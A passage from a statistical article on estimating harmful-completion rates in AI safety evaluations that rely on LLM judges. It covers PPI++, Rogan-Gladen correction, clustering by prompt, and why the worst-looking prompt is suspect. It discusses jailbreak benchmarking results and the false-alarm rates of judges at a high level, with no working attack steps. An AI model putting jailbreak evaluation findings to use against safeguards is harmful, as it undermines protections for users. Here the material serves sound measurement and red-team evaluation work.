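Evaluators who want to compare models, rather than check one against a limit, can use evalstats, a free Python package that Arawjo released with the paper. It applies PPI to nine standard statistical tests. In simulations with several kinds of judge bias, all nine tests kept false positives near the intended 5%, while the same tests on uncorrected judge scores often did not. For yes-or-no labels, better agreement between the judge and humans reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them.

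Only two of the nine tests, both versions of the t-test, have been validated for yes-or-no labels. Like PPI, the corrections need randomly chosen labels, and they became less reliable when Arawjo broke that assumption. An evaluator who samples completions for labeling separately by the judge's verdict should therefore not use these tests.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones is above 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the running example is just good enough on the original model, at 0.41, but too poor on the retrained one, at 0.12.

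The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is sensible for common behaviors, but when the true rate is 3.36%, a random sample of 15 completions contains no harmful ones 60% of the time.

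## What changes when many completions share a prompt?

The standard errors so far treat every completion as independent. But the 10,000 completions in the running example come from only 500 prompts, with 20 in each prompt cluster. Within a cluster, the model tends to respond similarly each time, and the judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses. Both tendencies make the sample less informative than the same number of independent completions. An evaluator who accounts for the model's consistency can easily forget to account for the judge's repeated mistakes.

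In Larsen's repeated sampling, the models refused most harmful prompts almost every time, and compliance varied mainly within a smaller set of borderline prompts.

Judges can be even more consistent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item of a benchmark ten times. Among items with the same true label, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones. Different completions of a prompt are less alike than repeated readings of one text, so the correlation between a judge's errors on them is probably lower. But errors also cluster on particular requirements. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checked answers against 130 checklist lines, and five of those lines accounted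 for 25 of its 85 errors. Similarly, a prompt that calls for an awkward distinction could cause a judge to make errors on many of its completions.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

*Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) defines the intraclass correlation, written r here, as the correlation between two values picked at random from the same cluster. It is also the share of total variance that lies between clusters. If the model complied about a third of the time on 52 of the 500 prompts and never on the other 448, it would produce the example's 336 harmful completions, and r would be 0.30.

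The variance of an average over k completions of one prompt includes k variances, each σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, each rσ²:

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

The factor 1 + (k − 1)r, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent completions. With 20 completions per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the raw rate's standard error is 2.6 times as large, or 0.51 percentage points instead of 0.20. The 10,000 completions then give about as much precision as 1,500 independent ones.

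A correlation of 0.3 between completions of the same prompt is realistic for behavior. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied how often language models name particular people, found a correlation of 0.26 with 20 completions per prompt. Its 2,400 responses gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured harmful compliance with three completions for each model-scenario pair. Accounting for the repeated completions made its intervals about 1.4 times as wide, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5.

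An evaluator can compute a clustered standard error without knowing the correlation between completions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method from the social sciences, which adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster and then squares each sum. If completions of a prompt are unrelated, the result matches the ordinary standard error, and if they are identical, each prompt counts as one observation.

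### Clustering in the judge's errors

Clustered error bars on the raw rate don't account for clustering in the calibration data used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge wrongly flags a certain kind of refusal, and one prompt in the calibration set elicits 20 such refusals, the evaluator may count 20 false alarms with the same cause. The ordinary formula treats them as 20 independent pieces of evidence about specificity.

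Suppose people label all 20 completions from each of 20 prompts, and the evaluation set uses other prompts. Assume the judge's labels for completions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, both across all completions and within the harmless and harmful groups separately. The roughly 13 harmful completions would come from about two prompts. The table shows how much each input contributes to the standard error of the Rogan-Gladen estimate, in percentage points.

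| Input | Clustering ignored | Clustering allowed for in the raw rate only | Clustering allowed for throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.29 |
| Sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Corrected rate | 1.11 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

An evaluator who accounts for clustering by prompt only in the raw rate would report a standard error half its true size, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about two thirds of the time.

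*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports a similar shortfall in simulations of a classifier's own metrics, such as sensitivity. In the simulations, between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, the true value of the metric was 90%, and the intraclass correlation was about 0.11. Intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value about 65% of the time.

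Errors don't always cluster, though. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* estimated how well three language models read dental X-rays, and it resampled whole patients to compute confidence intervals. One model had a sensitivity of 83.1% (interval 79.5% to 86.5%). The ordinary formula for 438 independent findings gives almost the same interval, so clustering by patient barely mattered. An evaluator has to estimate the clustering for each judge and set of prompts.

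### Twenty prompts or four hundred

For PPI++, the correlation that matters is between the correction residuals. A residual is the human label minus λ times the judge's label, so the correlation reflects both the model's consistency and the judge's repeated mistakes. When λ is 0.57, the residual is 1 for a harmful completion the judge missed, 0.43 for one it caught, and −0.57 for a false alarm.

With 400 independent labels, the standard error of PPI++ is 0.70 points. If the labels instead come from 20 prompts with 20 completions each, and residuals within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is again 6.7. The standard error then grows to about 1.8 points, the same as with about 60 independent labels.

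The next table compares other ways to allocate the same 400 labels. It assumes that the correlation is 0.3 throughout, including in the judge's 10,000 labels, and that the goal is to estimate the rate for prompts like these 500, not just for these 500.

| Completions that people label | Standard error, human labels alone (points) | Standard error, PPI++ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 400 prompts | 0.90 | 0.75 |
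| 400 at random from the 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Five from each of 80 prompts | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| All 20 from each of 20 prompts | 2.33 | 1.81 |

Labelling one completion per prompt is the most precise choice, though PPI++ still gives a value slightly above 0.70 because the judge's labels remain clustered. A random sample is slightly less precise because it sometimes includes several completions of the same prompt. Labelling several completions of one prompt may be cheaper, since annotators have to work out what would count as harmful only once. But labelling every completion of 20 prompts gives nearly six times the variance of one label per prompt, so it would have to cost far less per label to be worthwhile.

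Labeling many completions from a few prompts is even riskier when few prompts elicit the behavior. If only 52 of the 500 prompts ever elicit harmful completions, a random sample of 20 prompts would miss all 52 about 11% of the time, and people would read 400 completions without finding a harmful one. That would almost never happen if they read one completion from each of 400 prompts.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean result. The earlier upper limit of 1% after 300 clean labels assumes roughly independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same assumption in a similar calculation. If the 300 clean completions came from 15 prompts, and completions from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the 95% upper limit on the rate would be roughly 6%.

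### Cluster-Robust PPI++

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapt PPI++ to clustered data. They keep the estimate in the same form but change its standard error and the choice of λ. Both now depend on two sums for each prompt g:

$$\varepsilon_g=\sum_{\text{labelled}}(Y-\theta),\qquad Z_g=\sum_{\text{labelled}}(\hat Y-p)-\frac{m}{n}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}(\hat Y-p)$$

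Here "labelled" means labelled by people, and the judge has labelled everything. The first sum shows how far the prompt's human labels depart from the overall rate. The second shows whether the judge flagged unusually many of the prompt's human-labelled completions compared with the others. The error in the estimate is approximately the total of ε_g − λZ_g over all prompts, divided by m. Because prompts are independent of each other, the variance is

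$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_g(\varepsilon_g-\lambda Z_g)^2$$

with estimates in place of θ and p. The order of operations matters, because adding before squaring lets errors in the same direction reinforce each other. Four misses in four different prompts add about 4 to the sum of squares, while four misses in one prompt add about 16.

Minimizing this variance gives the cluster-aware weight:

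$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_g\varepsilon_gZ_g}{\sum_gZ_g^2}$$

To calculate the weight λ, the evaluator first sets it to 1 to get a preliminary estimate of θ. When many completions share a prompt, the weight depends on how well the judge's scores track human labels from prompt to prompt. Suppose people label every completion for each prompt they sample. The judge should then get more weight than its accuracy on single completions suggests if its errors mostly cancel within each prompt, and less if they mostly run in the same direction.

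A prompt may have both human-labelled and judge-only completions, and most do when people label a few completions from each prompt. Ordinary PPI++ doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the evaluation and calibration sets are independent. The formulas above include both kinds of completion in the same prompt's sums, so the variance accounts for the dependence between them. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier method that also handles clusters, but it requires people to label either all of a cluster or none of it, and it uses resampling instead of a formula.

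Broska and Howes assume that prompts are a random sample and that the choice of completions to label doesn't depend on their content. An evaluator therefore can't combine their formulas directly with the earlier 83-to-17 split by the judge's verdict. Their theory also applies to large numbers of prompts, so collecting many completions from a few prompts doesn't meet its conditions.

### The television-news test

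Broska and Howes tested their method on Japanese television news rather than an AI evaluation. People had marked the politicians visible in 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts, and a face-recognition system had labelled the same frames. They wanted to estimate how often the prime minister was on screen. The true figure was 10.9%, and the system missed 18% of his appearances. Frames from the same broadcast were very similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.71 for the human labels and 0.50 for the system's errors.

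They drew 2,266 broadcasts with replacement, revealed some of the human labels and computed 95% intervals, repeating this 2,500 times for each setting. They revealed either every label in some broadcasts or the labels for a random share of frames across all broadcasts. The last two columns give the typical error in percentage points.

| Labels revealed | Coverage, ordinary PPI++ | Coverage, Cluster-Robust PPI++ | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, Cluster-Robust PPI++ |
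|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of broadcasts, in full | 27% | 88% | 3.18 | 1.36 |
| 25% of broadcasts, in full | 26% | 94% | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| 5% of frames, spread out | 54% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 25% of frames, spread out | 33% | 94% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Ordinary PPI++ did not reach 60% coverage in any setting. When the labels were spread out, its coverage fell as the number of labels grew. More labels shrank its reported standard error but did little to reduce the error due to chance in which broadcasts were sampled.

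Which frames people labelled mattered more than how many. Labelling 5% of the frames across all broadcasts gave about the same accuracy as labelling 65% of the broadcasts in full. But spreading the labels left less for PPI++ to improve, because it uses the system's predictions to correct for an unrepresentative calibration set, and labels from every broadcast are already fairly representative.

Clustered error bars around the system's uncorrected rate contained the true figure only about 20% of the time, because the system's misses made the estimate about 1.8 points too low.

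Ignoring clusters would probably reduce coverage less in an AI evaluation than with frames, because frames taken a second apart are often nearly identical, while the measured correlation between completions in *Who Gets Named* was 0.26. But few evaluations have 2,266 prompts, and many count behaviors much rarer than 10.9%.

### Planning where to put the labels

Broska and Howes also derive a formula that predicts the variance before anyone labels anything. Its three design settings are the number of prompts, the share μ of completions that people label, and η, which describes how concentrated the labels are. When η is 0, people label completions at random across all prompts, and when it is 1, they label every completion of the prompts they choose. The formula also needs six averages that describe the data. The human labels, the judge's labels and the product of the two each have one average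 over single completions and one over pairs of completions from the same prompt.

If every prompt has K completions, the part of the formula for human labels alone reduces to a familiar design effect:

$$1+(K-1)\,r\,[\mu+\eta(1-\mu)]$$

With 20 completions per prompt, a correlation of 0.3 and human labels on 4% of completions, this factor is 1.23 for random labels and 6.7 for whole prompts. These factors give the table's standard errors of 1.00 and 2.33 points for 400 labels, and the full formula gives the PPI++ figures of 0.82 and 1.81. As μ approaches 1, people label nearly everything, so the bracket approaches 1 whatever η is. In the television data, concentrating the labels nearly doubled the error when people labelled 5% of frames but raised it by at most 7% when they labelled half or more.

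The formula's predictions were within 5% of the simulated errors in all 209 designs that Broska and Howes tried. But they calculated the six averages from the full data, while an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot. A pilot with only one label per prompt can't show how alike the completions of a prompt are, so some prompts need at least two labels. Broska and Howes warn that estimates from a small pilot can even produce a negative predicted variance. The estimates are less reliable still when the behavior is rare, because the estimated correlation may depend on one or two prompts.

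### Clustering the Rogan-Gladen correction

The same approach works for Rogan-Gladen. Its linear approximation expresses the error in the corrected rate through the errors in the raw rate, specificity and sensitivity. Each of those is an average over completions, so the evaluator can add up each prompt's share of all three:

$$u_g=\frac1J\left[\sum_{\text{evaluation}}\frac{\hat Y-p}{n}+(1-\theta)\sum_{\text{harmless}}\frac{1-q_0-\hat Y}{m_0}-\theta\sum_{\text{harmful}}\frac{\hat Y-q_1}{m_1}\right]$$

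The last two sums cover the prompt's human-labelled completions. The variance is the sum of u_g² over all prompts. If no two completions share a prompt, this gives the earlier variance formula.

Resampling avoids the linear approximation. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the original data contains, with replacement. Each draw includes all of the prompt's completions and their judge and human labels. The evaluator then recalculates the raw rate, sensitivity, specificity and corrected rate, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the corrected rates forms the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters when it computes intervals for evaluation scores.

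*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounted for clustering by paper only in part. A judge decided whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made similar points, and the study used Rogan-Gladen to correct the share of pairs judged similar. Its bootstrap resampled 82 whole papers to recalculate the raw rate, but it drew the judge's sensitivity and specificity from formulas that treat the 164 human-labelled pairs as independent. If several of those pairs came from the same paper and the judge made related errors on them, the confidence intervals are too narrow.

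Drawing the error rates separately also removes any correlation between them and the raw rate. Chen and colleagues' large-sample result for Rogan-Gladen has the same limitation, because it assumes independent evaluation and calibration sets. When the sets share prompts, a prompt that provokes false alarms raises the raw rate and lowers the estimated specificity. The correction then subtracts more false alarms, so the two errors partly cancel. Separate resampling doesn't account for this cancellation, which makes the interval too wide.

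The interval can also be too narrow. Suppose the judge misses a larger share of harmful completions on the prompts that elicit the most harm. If the sample happens to contain many such prompts, the raw rate is too high and the estimated sensitivity is too low, and both errors raise the corrected rate. With 20 labelled prompts out of 500, ignoring this link between the two errors would change the standard error in the running example by about 5% at most. The effect can be larger when labelled prompts make up more of the evaluation.

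Comparing two models is easier when both answer the same prompts. An unusually provocative prompt tends to raise both rates, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the usual design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction. For corrected rates, the evaluator can subtract one model's u_g from the other's for each prompt before squaring, or use the same resampled prompts for both models.

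### When there are few prompts

With few prompts, a clustered standard error is unreliable and usually too small. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Fifty clusters may not be enough. In the television test, Cluster-Robust PPI++ had only 88% coverage when people labelled 5% of the broadcasts (about 113) in full. Broadcasts ranged from 3 to 438 frames, so a few long ones could dominate the result. Rare behavior has a similar effect even if every prompt has 20 completions, because a few prompts contain most of the harmful completions.

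Broska and Howes include no small-sample correction. A simple partial fix is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with the larger value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this for 25 judge models from eight vendors, treating each vendor as a cluster. For 20 labelled prompts, the multiplier is 2.09. The interval for the PPI++ estimate of 3.39%, calculated on the log-odds scale, is then about 1.1% to 10%, compared with 2.3% to 5.1% for independent labels. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow if only two of the 20 prompts have harmful completions.

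Anglin's simulations support the t adjustment for simple proportions. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, an interval that allowed for clustering had 93.0% coverage, and the adjustment raised coverage to 94.7%. Resampling whole people gave 91.7%. Resampling people and then texts within each person gave 94.7%, but Anglin found this method too conservative when people wrote only about three texts each.

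Some resamples of the prompts may contain no completions that humans labelled harmful, so the evaluator can't calculate sensitivity from them. If all the harmful completions come from two of 20 prompts, this happens in about 12% of resamples. Anglin stabilizes resampling by adding an artificial cluster with one correct and one incorrect classification, or one of each of the four outcomes for metrics that need them all. Anglin didn't test this on corrected rates, where it could cause a noticeable bias. In the running example, the extra false alarm would lower the estimated specificity, which would lower the corrected rate by about a third of a percentage point.

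Another option is a Bayesian model. *Position* (2025) advises against normal-approximation intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and describes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. An evaluator could extend this model to let the judge's error rates vary between prompts, but with two harmful prompts the result would depend heavily on the prior.

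### A fixed list of prompts

All these calculations treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, but an evaluator may only want the model's average behavior on these 500 prompts. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes a design-based view in which uncertainty comes only from sampling a fixed population. When the 500 prompts are the whole target, differences between them are part of the quantity being measured and no longer add uncertainty to the raw rate. With a correlation of 0.3, the raw rate's standard error falls from 0.51 points to 0.16.

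The human labels need separate treatment because people may have labelled only some of the prompts. The next table gives the standard error of PPI++ for both targets.

| Completions that people label | Target: prompts like these (points) | Target: these 500 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 400 prompts | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 400 at random from the 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| All 20 from each of 20 prompts | 1.81 | 1.76 |

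If the list of prompts is fixed and people label 400 completions chosen at random, the earlier figure of 0.70 is still correct, even though completions of the same prompt are alike. Fixing the list hardly helps if people instead label every completion of 20 prompts, because those 20 are still a small sample of the 500. Cluster-Robust PPI++ estimates the uncertainty for the larger population of prompts, so its intervals are wider than necessary for a fixed list.

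An evaluator who wants to generalize also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Miller gives the example of a benchmark that contains the same questions translated into several languages. If 500 harmful prompts are 50 requests in ten wordings each, the evaluator should cluster by request. If researchers picked the prompts because earlier models had failed on them, a clustered interval doesn't make the result apply to ordinary harmful requests.

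## How do judge errors distort per-prompt and worst-case results?

The 336 harmful completions in the running example could come from 17 prompts that elicit harm almost every time, or from 336 prompts that each do so once. The overall rate is 3.36% either way, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful completion is 3.4% in the first case and 67% in the second. Evaluators therefore often also report results by prompt, such as the share of prompts that ever elicit harm or the prompt that elicits it most often. Judge errors can distort these figures far more than the overall rate.

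### The spread between prompts

Let θi be the underlying harmful rate for prompt i, meaning the share of its completions that would be harmful if the evaluator sampled a very large number of them. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every prompt, the underlying judged rate is

$$p_i=(1-q_0)+J\theta_i$$

The constant term, 1 − q0, is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect the spread. J shrinks every difference between prompts, and the variance shrinks by its square:

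$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)=J^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i)$$

In the running example J² is 0.49, so the judged rates have about half the variance of the underlying rates. In the earlier scenario, the model complies about a third of the time on 52 prompts and never on the other 448. The standard deviation across prompts is 9.9 percentage points for the underlying rates and 6.9 for the judged rates. The judged rates make the model look more uniform than it is, although they keep the prompts in the right order.

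Each judged share comes from only 20 completions, so the shares also vary by chance, which raises their standard deviation to about 8.0 points. To estimate the variance of the true shares, the evaluator takes the variance of the judged shares, subtracts the average of p̂i(1 − p̂i)/19, which estimates the variance due to chance, and divides the result by J².

### False weak spots and hidden ones

The judge probably doesn't make errors at the same rate on every prompt. Suppose the model gives 20 harmless answers to prompt A, but the judge labels 12 of them harmful. On prompt B, 12 of the model's 20 answers are harmful, and the judge misses all 12. The model then appears to give harmful answers to prompt A 60% of the time and to prompt B never, when the reverse is true. The overall rate is still correct because the 12 false alarms and 12 misses cancel.

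Correcting for the judge's average error doesn't help with either prompt. PPI subtracts the judge's average overcount, 0.64 percentage points, which turns prompt A's 60% into 59.4% and prompt B's 0% into −0.6%. Rogan-Gladen, which uses the judge's average error rates, does worse, turning 60% into 84% and 0% into −2.4%. Each method applies a single increasing formula to every prompt's measured rate, so neither can change the order of the prompts.

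Judges make these mistakes more often on some requests than on others. *GuidedBench* (2025) sorts jailbreak judges' false positives into types, including general advice, answers that only repeat the question, and answers to a different question, such as how to disarm a bomb instead of how to build one. If a model usually responds to a request in one of these ways, the judge may wrongly flag most of the completions for that request.

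A judge can also make the same miss repeatedly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read some of the responses that a panel of judges had unanimously called harmful. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, then usually supplied the requested content. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would miss such responses every time.

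Using a second judge may not reveal the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses to 100 harmful requests. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their average accuracy was close to chance, but it would be higher on ordinary output, because the study included only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals.

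Dividing the variance by J² also fails to recover the true spread when the judge's error rates differ between prompts. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate varies so that its errors on a prompt's harmless completions have a correlation of 0.3, as in the previous section. The judged rates then have a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, nearly the same as the true 9.9, but half of the variance comes from the judge. Dividing the variance by J² would give a standard deviation of 13.9 points, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected figure.

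A reliable estimate for one prompt therefore needs human labels from that prompt. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that applying one average correction to many related estimates causes bias when the judge's errors differ even mildly between them. The paper's method uses labels from other tasks to learn how judge scores relate to human scores, but still corrects each estimate with its own labels. Its case study collected 40 labelled items for each of 72 comparisons, with five people rating each item.

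That method helps less when the judge only answers yes or no. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, once λ is tuned for each task, any large-sample gain over PPI++ must come from a nonlinear relationship, so yes-or-no labels can't produce one. An evaluator could still use λ from the other prompts instead of estimating it from a few labels. But even 20 labels per prompt would require reading all 10,000 completions in the running example.

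Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, correct each estimate separately and then pull it towards the judge's prediction. This can reduce the total error over many prompts. But it seems a poor way to check a suspected weak spot, because it pulls the estimate towards the judgment in doubt.

### At least one failure in 20 tries

Many safety evaluations count a prompt as a failure if any of its completions is harmful. This is a sensible measure when an attacker can keep trying, but it also gives the judge 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that an entirely safe prompt gets at least one flag is

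$$1-q_0^{20}=1-0.9834^{20}=28\%$$

In the scenario with 52 vulnerable prompts out of 500, nearly all 52 produce a harmful completion in 20 tries, so the true share of prompts that fail at least once is 10.4%. The judge would also wrongly flag at least one completion for about 127 of the 448 safe prompts, and would therefore report 36%. With 100 completions per prompt, it would wrongly flag 81% of the safe prompts at least once. The same judge overstates the overall rate of harmful completions by only 0.64 percentage points.

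Most published judges would do worse. Mu measured false-positive rates of 3.9% and 5.8% for JADES. At those rates, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of 20 independent tries on 55% and 70% of safe prompts, respectively.

Vets have the same difficulty when they test whole herds. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols* calculates that, at the average published specificity of a tuberculosis test, testing a disease-free UK herd of average size would produce at least one false positive nine times out of ten. At the government's estimate of 99.9% specificity, it would do so only one time in ten.

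Clustered errors lower the 28% because the same number of false alarms falls on fewer prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* models repeated judgments with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each item has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution. Applied to prompts, this model gives the following figures for safe prompts with 20 completions each.

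| Correlation between false alarms on a prompt | At least one flag | At least two flags | Average flags on a flagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 4.3% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 7.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4.2% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 20 |

So clustering produces fewer false failures, but they are more convincing because a larger share of them have at least two flags. This weakens the obvious remedy of requiring two flags before counting a prompt as a failure. The rule cuts false failures from 28% to 4.3% when errors are independent, but only from 9% to 5.8% when their correlation is 0.3. It also misses more real failures. If the model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, the rule lowers the chance of counting that prompt from 65% to 28%, assuming independent errors.

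### Evidence from repeated attempts

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar calculation. With 50 independent tries per request, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would count 39.5% of safe requests as successful attacks. Both the 1% rate and the independence are illustrative assumptions.

They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times each with no jailbreak. With a single response per request, the success rate had been zero according to all three of their automated judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers looked through the responses and estimated the rate at about 42%, using personal judgment rather than a written rubric.

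If 42% is about right, the phrase search was wrong about more than half of the requests, partly because such searches also count incoherent text. But most of the increase Qwen reported was probably real. The experiment can't show how quickly false alarms accumulate, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure any judge's error rates. They also don't make clear whether Qwen scored all 100 responses or one that another model had picked, so we can't work backwards from the 50% either.

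Two other papers have human labels, but only for flagged responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people called 1,437 of 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper prints 78%, which doesn't match its counts). One of the attacks, best-of-N, tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. The paper corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of that attack's flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction probably lowers the rates too much, because a request with several flagged responses counts as a success if even one of the flags is right.

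*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this and finds a much smaller effect. Two people checked 400 flagged responses and confirmed 59% of flags when the model had answered once, and 54% when only one of many samples had been flagged. But most successful runs had several flags, so the correction made little difference. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the success rate over 50 samples from 65% to 62%.

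The small effect assumes that false alarms are independent. If each of five flags has a 46% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all five are false is only 2%. If the five flags are always either all false or all correct, that chance is 46%. Neither paper estimates how strongly false alarms cluster on a request, so the real correction could lie anywhere between these extremes.

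### Why the worst-looking prompt is suspect

A prompt's judged rate depends on its true rate, which completions the model happened to produce, and the judge's error on that prompt. Picking the highest of 500 judged rates favours prompts where chance and judge error both raised the rate.

Chance alone can inflate the worst-case estimate. Even if the judge had the same error rates on every prompt, the most-flagged of the 52 vulnerable prompts would typically have nine or ten flags out of 20. The Rogan-Gladen correction would turn that into an estimated harmful rate of 62% to 69%, although the true rate is 32% for each of the 52.

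Uneven judge errors can put a safe prompt at the top. With the correlation of 0.3 between false alarms, about three of the 448 safe prompts would have at least half of their completions flagged, compared with about one of the 52 vulnerable ones. The prompt that looks worst would then more likely be one that never elicits harm. (This is a calculation from the beta-binomial model, and real judges may cluster their errors more or less than that.)

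### What people should read

Having people confirm every flag is the remedy for false weak spots that takes the least labeling effort. In the running example, it takes 400 labels and removes all 160 false alarms. It works especially well for estimating the share of prompts with at least one harmful completion, because the judge only has to catch one harmful completion per prompt. In the scenario with 52 vulnerable prompts, confirmation would lower the reported share from 36% to 10.3% if misses are independent, compared with a true share of 10.4%. In *Occurrence and spread of influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection in Norwegian pig herds*, Norwegian vets similarly ran a second test on every positive sample, which raised specificity for whole herds to almost 100%.

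Confirming flags doesn't help with prompt B, where the judge flagged nothing. Franco acknowledges this limitation of a study of three Anthropic models, in which a panel of five judge models re-examined every attack that a first scorer had flagged. The panel rejected between 6% and 85% of the flags, depending on the attack and the model, but it never saw anything the first scorer had missed. One of the attacks also stopped as soon as the scorer reported success, so a false alarm could end a search before it found a real jailbreak. A panel of models is also weaker than human confirmation. The strictest member of this panel confirmed 20% of the flags, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

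If the evaluator picks the ten worst-looking prompts and samples each again, the luck behind the first results doesn't carry over, because the new completions played no part in the selection. *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes a related argument for evaluating each attack prompt up to ten times, since a stricter standard filters out prompts that passed once by chance. But the judge will probably mislabel prompt A's new answers as it did the old ones, so people need to label them. With 50 human labels on fresh completions, the standard error for a prompt with a true rate of 32% is about 6.6 percentage points.

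Labeling unflagged completions is the only way to find prompt B. Labeling one of its 20 completions at random would reveal a harmful one 60% of the time, and labeling three would reveal at least one 95% of the time. The earlier design for estimating the overall rate, which draws 332 unflagged completions from all prompts together, would include at least one of prompt B's 12 misses only about a third of the time.

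| What people label | Number of labels | Prompt A, a false weak spot | Prompt B, a hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged completion | 400 | Cleared | Missed |
| 50 fresh completions from each of the ten worst-looking prompts | 500 | Cleared, if selected | Missed, because it isn't selected |
| One unflagged completion from each prompt | About 500 | Not cleared | Found 60% of the time |
| Three unflagged completions from each prompt | About 1,500 | Not cleared | Found 95% of the time |

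An evaluator who can collect 900 labels should probably check every flagged completion and read one unflagged completion from each prompt. If that unflagged completion is harmful, that is a reason to read the rest of the prompt's completions. This would still miss many prompts on which the model complies only occasionally. If a prompt has one harmful completion in 20 and the judge misses it, reading one unflagged completion at random has only a 5% chance of finding it.

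## Does a correction carry over to another model or attack?

An evaluator who has paid for 400 human labels on one model will want to reuse them for the next model, or for the same model under a new attack. So far, the calibration set has usually been a sample of the completions the evaluator wants to measure. When the labels come from a different model or attack, each method works only if some property of the judge or the model is the same in both settings.

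### What has to stay the same

| Method | What calibration and evaluation must have in common |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The true rate |
| PPI | The judge's average error, p − θ |
| Weighting by verdict | The harmful shares among flagged and unflagged completions |
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |

Lee and colleagues set out these conditions and argue that the last is the most realistic, because evaluators usually run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets. But evaluators expect the true rate to differ between models. When it does, the average error and the harmful shares also change, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the running example, the true rate is 3.36% and 60% of flagged completions are harmful. For the retrained model, the true rate is 0.5% and only 18% of flagged completions are harmful, while the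 judge's average overcount rises from 0.64 to 1.50 percentage points.

The next table shows the effect of calibrating on the original model and applying the result to two other cases. One column covers the retrained model, and the other covers the original model under an attack that raises the true rate to 20%. The samples are large enough that sampling error is negligible, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same throughout.

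| Estimate | True rate 0.5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| PPI | 1.4% | 15.0% |
| Weighting by verdict | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.5% | 20.0% |

Weighting by verdict does worse than no correction at all in both columns. When the true rate changes, the raw rate changes by J times as much, and a method that gives the judge's labels a weight of λ passes on λ times that. The estimate therefore follows only a share λJ of the real change, and its bias is

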